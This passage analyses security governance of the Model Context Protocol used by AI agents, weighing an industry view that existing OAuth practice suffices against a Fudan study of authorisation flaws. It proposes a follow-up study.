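According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, the security company Ox Security blamed an "architectural design decision" in Anthropic's MCP software kits for a flaw that could let attackers run commands. Anthropic called it expected behaviour, which left individual projects to protect themselves. The dispute is about running commands, not OAuth, but an architecture would have made clear who was responsible for the protection. Ox sells security products, so it benefits from the attention.

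Tabata takes the opposite view in his September 2026 post for the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, arguing that companies have dealt with all these problems before. Ordinary OAuth systems already have to find the right authorisation server, keep credentials separate and support tasks that continue after the user has left. Agents make such tasks more common and connect more organisations, but he thinks companies can manage this by applying existing practices consistently to hosts, servers and the services behind them.

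The Fudan results partly support him. Reusable authorisation codes, missing PKCE and unchecked return addresses are old mistakes with known remedies, and correcting them requires no new architecture. But developers who consistently followed the March 2025 advice would still have had the most common flaw, because they would have left registration open to attackers. Fixing that required a change to the design, although the new way of identifying clients comes from a draft OAuth standard.

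Zhou and colleagues describe the delegated-authorisation flaws as coordination failures between separate systems. Each company can configure its own OAuth login correctly and still lose track of which user or client a request belongs to when the request passes to the next system. Tabata advises applying good practice across the whole chain of systems, but in many MCP deployments no single company controls it. A large employer may come closest, since it can use an extension that lets administrators approve servers centrally, but that extension is also optional.

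The two views therefore disagree mainly about who has to make OAuth work. MCP can probably keep OAuth, but it needs an architecture, meaning a plan that sets out which servers must require a login, what a server may do with its own credentials, and who checks that protections carry over from one system to the next. The current specification partly covers the last two points and leaves the first to each developer.

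Researchers could test this by repeating the Fudan study on servers that fully follow the July 2026 rules. Tabata's advice would look sufficient if most of the remaining flaws were reusable codes or missing PKCE. But if systems still mishandled return addresses and user identities when passing them to each other, developers would need more than consistent use of OAuth.
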